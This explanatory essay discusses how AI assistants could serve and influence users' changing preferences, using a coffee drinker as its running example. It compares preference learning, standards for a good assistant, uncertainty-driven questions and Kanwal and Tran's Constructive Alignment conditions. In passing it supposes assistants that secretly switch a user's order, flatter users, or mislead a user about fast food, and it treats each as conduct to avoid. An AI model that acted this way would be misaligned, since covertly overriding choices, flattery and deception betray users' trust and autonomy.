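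The more serious problem is that general values don't determine most everyday choices. Suppose coffee adds 2 to a woman's achievement and takes 1 from her health, while tea adds 1 to her achievement and doesn't affect her health. If both values have equal weight, each drink scores 1, and the noisy-choice model predicts that she will choose coffee half the time. But she might choose it on 90 mornings in 100 because she loves the flavour. Her sister could have the same values and hate coffee. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that values shape broad patterns of choice without determining particular choices.

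General values are more useful for setting limits on what a taste can justify. If she cares about her health and sleeps badly, the assistant has a reason to suggest decaf after lunch, even if she would enjoy an espresso more. It could also state that reason so she can correct it. *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment* argues similarly for rewards that encode moral values explicitly, because a system trained on ordinary preference data has to deduce them.

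### Standards for a good assistant

Designers could also aim at a standard for the assistant's conduct, which might stay the same while the woman's tastes and values change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong final target because people construct them from reasons and values, and because preferring something doesn't show that satisfying the preference is good. Better information also doesn't settle which preference to serve when a person has simply changed.

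Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept preference learning for narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a journey. In these tasks people usually know how to trade price against quality or time against comfort, so a reward function can represent what they want well enough. Ordering today's coffee is probably such a task. Planning someone's breakfasts for ten years involves questions about who she will become, and for this Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant.

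In their view, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows a person's preferences for certain, or carelessly apply them from one setting to another. When a choice is hard, the assistant helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests and leaves room for them to change, but doesn't manipulate her. It also considers other people.

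For the coffee drinker, these standards would favour ordering her usual coffee and checking with her if she starts leaving it half-finished. If she wanted to cut down, the assistant would help her, even on mornings when she would otherwise have ordered another cup. It would not make coffee at home if her partner couldn't stand the smell, or secretly switch her order to decaf for her own good.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers could train systems to follow such standards with existing methods. One is constitutional AI, in which a language model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles and then learns from the revisions. The assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to decide how to help, but satisfying them would not be its final aim.

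The standards cover how an assistant should behave more than what it should serve, and some of them depend on distinctions that are hard to draw. An assistant may support change through "normatively acceptable" exploration, reflection or drift, but it still needs to know whether fifty unpleasant cups of coffee are an acceptable exploration. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. That would give the standards some legitimacy, but a majority might agree that assistants should discourage caffeine, and this woman might reasonably object.

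The standards may also change. Someone who has used a flattering chatbot for years could come to think of flattery as part of good service. If developers learned their standard for a good assistant from such users, it would reflect the acquired taste.

### Uncertainty about preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell keeps preferences as the target. In his 2019 proposal, as Butlin describes it, AI systems should learn what individual people value and derive their objectives from that. Russell and others add that the system should remain uncertain about what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also include this uncertainty in their ideal assistant, so the disagreement is mainly about whether uncertainty is enough.

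Uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to ask. Suppose coffee is worth 3 to a woman if she still likes it and −2 if she has gone off it, and tea is worth 1 either way. A question costs her 0.2 in annoyance. If q is the probability that she has gone off coffee, then

value of serving coffee = 3(1 − q) − 2q = 3 − 5q

value of asking first = 3(1 − q) + q − 0.2 = 2.8 − 2q

At q = 0.3, asking is worth 2.2 and serving coffee without asking is worth 1.5. Asking is better than serving coffee whenever q is above about 0.07. Because her taste may change, the assistant should let q rise between observations, as a Kalman filter increases its variance.

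Asking helps when the assistant doesn't know her taste, but not when it knows both her present and her future taste and has to choose between them. One could treat that choice as a further uncertainty and put weights on the two tastes. Take the dish that takes three servings to like. Over ten dinners, it scores −20 by the woman's initial taste and 30 by the acquired one, while the familiar dish scores 10 by both. If w is the weight on her acquired taste, the new dish is better when

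−20(1 − w) + 30w > 10

which means that w must be above 0.6. Watching her eat could improve the estimates of −20 and 30, but it could not show what w should be. She might have an opinion about that, and the assistant could ask, but then the target would include her judgement about her tastes as well as the tastes themselves.

### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran accept that an AI system will influence people's preferences, and try to govern how it does so. They call this Constructive Alignment. In their model, a person has a preference state θ, which contains the four layers, and a set of beliefs b about the world. Each interaction follows the rule

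(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

In this model, x is the state of the world, a is the system's action and m is the way the system presents information and options. The marks on the left stand for the next step, and ~ means the new values come from the probability distribution P. An assistant that suggests coffee chooses a. Designers who make coffee the default on the order screen choose m. Because the model separates a from m, we can ask which one changed her taste.

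The system tries to improve the person's well-being over the whole course of the interaction, without knowing exactly what that consists of. Five conditions limit how it may do this:

| Condition | What it requires | What an assistant would have to measure for coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The layers of her preferences must not conflict too much over time | How far her craving, goals, identity and values favour different drinks |
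| Reflective endorsement | At the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went | Whether she would have wanted a different course |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must stay within a set distance of what they would have been otherwise | What she would be drinking if the assistant had behaved differently |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences must not grow | What she believes about caffeine, sleep and cost |
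| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less sure the system is of her preferences, the more it must protect her future options | How easily she could still go back to tea |

Epistemic integrity is probably the easiest to measure. Suppose the woman forecasts a 20% chance that drinking coffee after lunch will keep her awake that night, and it does. The Brier score, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, so her error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If the assistant explains how long caffeine lasts and she revises her forecast to 70%, her error the next time coffee keeps her awake is 0.09. Over many days, an assistant could check whether her forecasts were improving. But even with accurate beliefs about sleep, she would still have to decide how much of it she is willing to lose for a good coffee.

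Inner coherence is easier to calculate than to interpret. If her craving favours coffee on 90% of mornings and her commitment to depend less on caffeine favours it on 20%, the assistant could compute the gap and then reduce it by weakening either one. Marta's layers would agree if she lost her craving for cigarettes, but they would also agree if she stopped minding it. Kanwal and Tran suggest adjusting practical goals to support deeper commitments, which favours the first solution. That assumes the deeper layer should prevail, but the woman whose upbringing makes her feel guilty about enjoying coffee is a reason to doubt that it always should.

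Under reflective endorsement, the person judges by the preferences she has at the end, so this target shares the weakness of the final-reward objective. Kanwal and Tran note that her verdict depends on when she is asked, and mention averaging over a period as an alternative. Averaging would help with passing moods, but not with a habit that lasts the whole period.

The limit on influence should prevent the worst cases, but any lasting taste that the assistant helped to create would eventually break it, however slowly the taste formed and however glad she was to have it. At each step, the formula for the limit measures the gap between her expected preferences under the assistant and under some baseline. It then adds up the gaps and compares the total with a budget. Suppose she would have chosen coffee on 10% of mornings without the assistant and now chooses it on 90%. That gap adds 0.8 to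 the total every day, so a budget of 80 runs out after 100 days.

A second limit is supposed to control the speed of change, but it caps the size of the same gap. A taste that formed gradually over ten years could exceed it, while a smaller overnight change would not. Limiting how much the gap can grow in a day would fit the stated purpose better.

Both limits also depend on the baseline. Teaching a woman to like coffee uses up the budget if designers compare the assistant with doing nothing, but may use up none of it if they compare the assistant with friends who would have taught her anyway. A do-nothing baseline would count helping Marta quit as influence, but would not count leaving her addicted. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate for addiction, and say that the right comparison for education might be a human tutor.

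The conditions work better together than separately. Suppose Alice's assistant falsely told her that fast food was harmless. She might end up content and free of inner conflict, but her beliefs would be less accurate, so the assistant would violate the epistemic integrity condition. If it only distracted her from true worries about her health, it could meet that condition too. The limit on influence would then have to rule this out, and whether it did would depend on the baseline and the budget.

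Kanwal and Tran describe their five conditions as one possible set and leave the distances, tolerances and baselines open. They have not yet tested the framework on people. The conditions let researchers examine more than whether someone is satisfied, but researchers need a view about which changes are improvements to choose the settings. Deciding whether a change of taste is an improvement is much the same as deciding whether the person would endorse it.

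They also propose that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. An app that repeats an order the woman placed herself may need only a simple record of her preferences and an easy way to change the order. An assistant that chooses all her drinks and answers her questions about caffeine would need much stronger safeguards. Its designers should probably measure her tastes and beliefs before it begins, and keep tea on the menu even if she hasn't ordered it for years.
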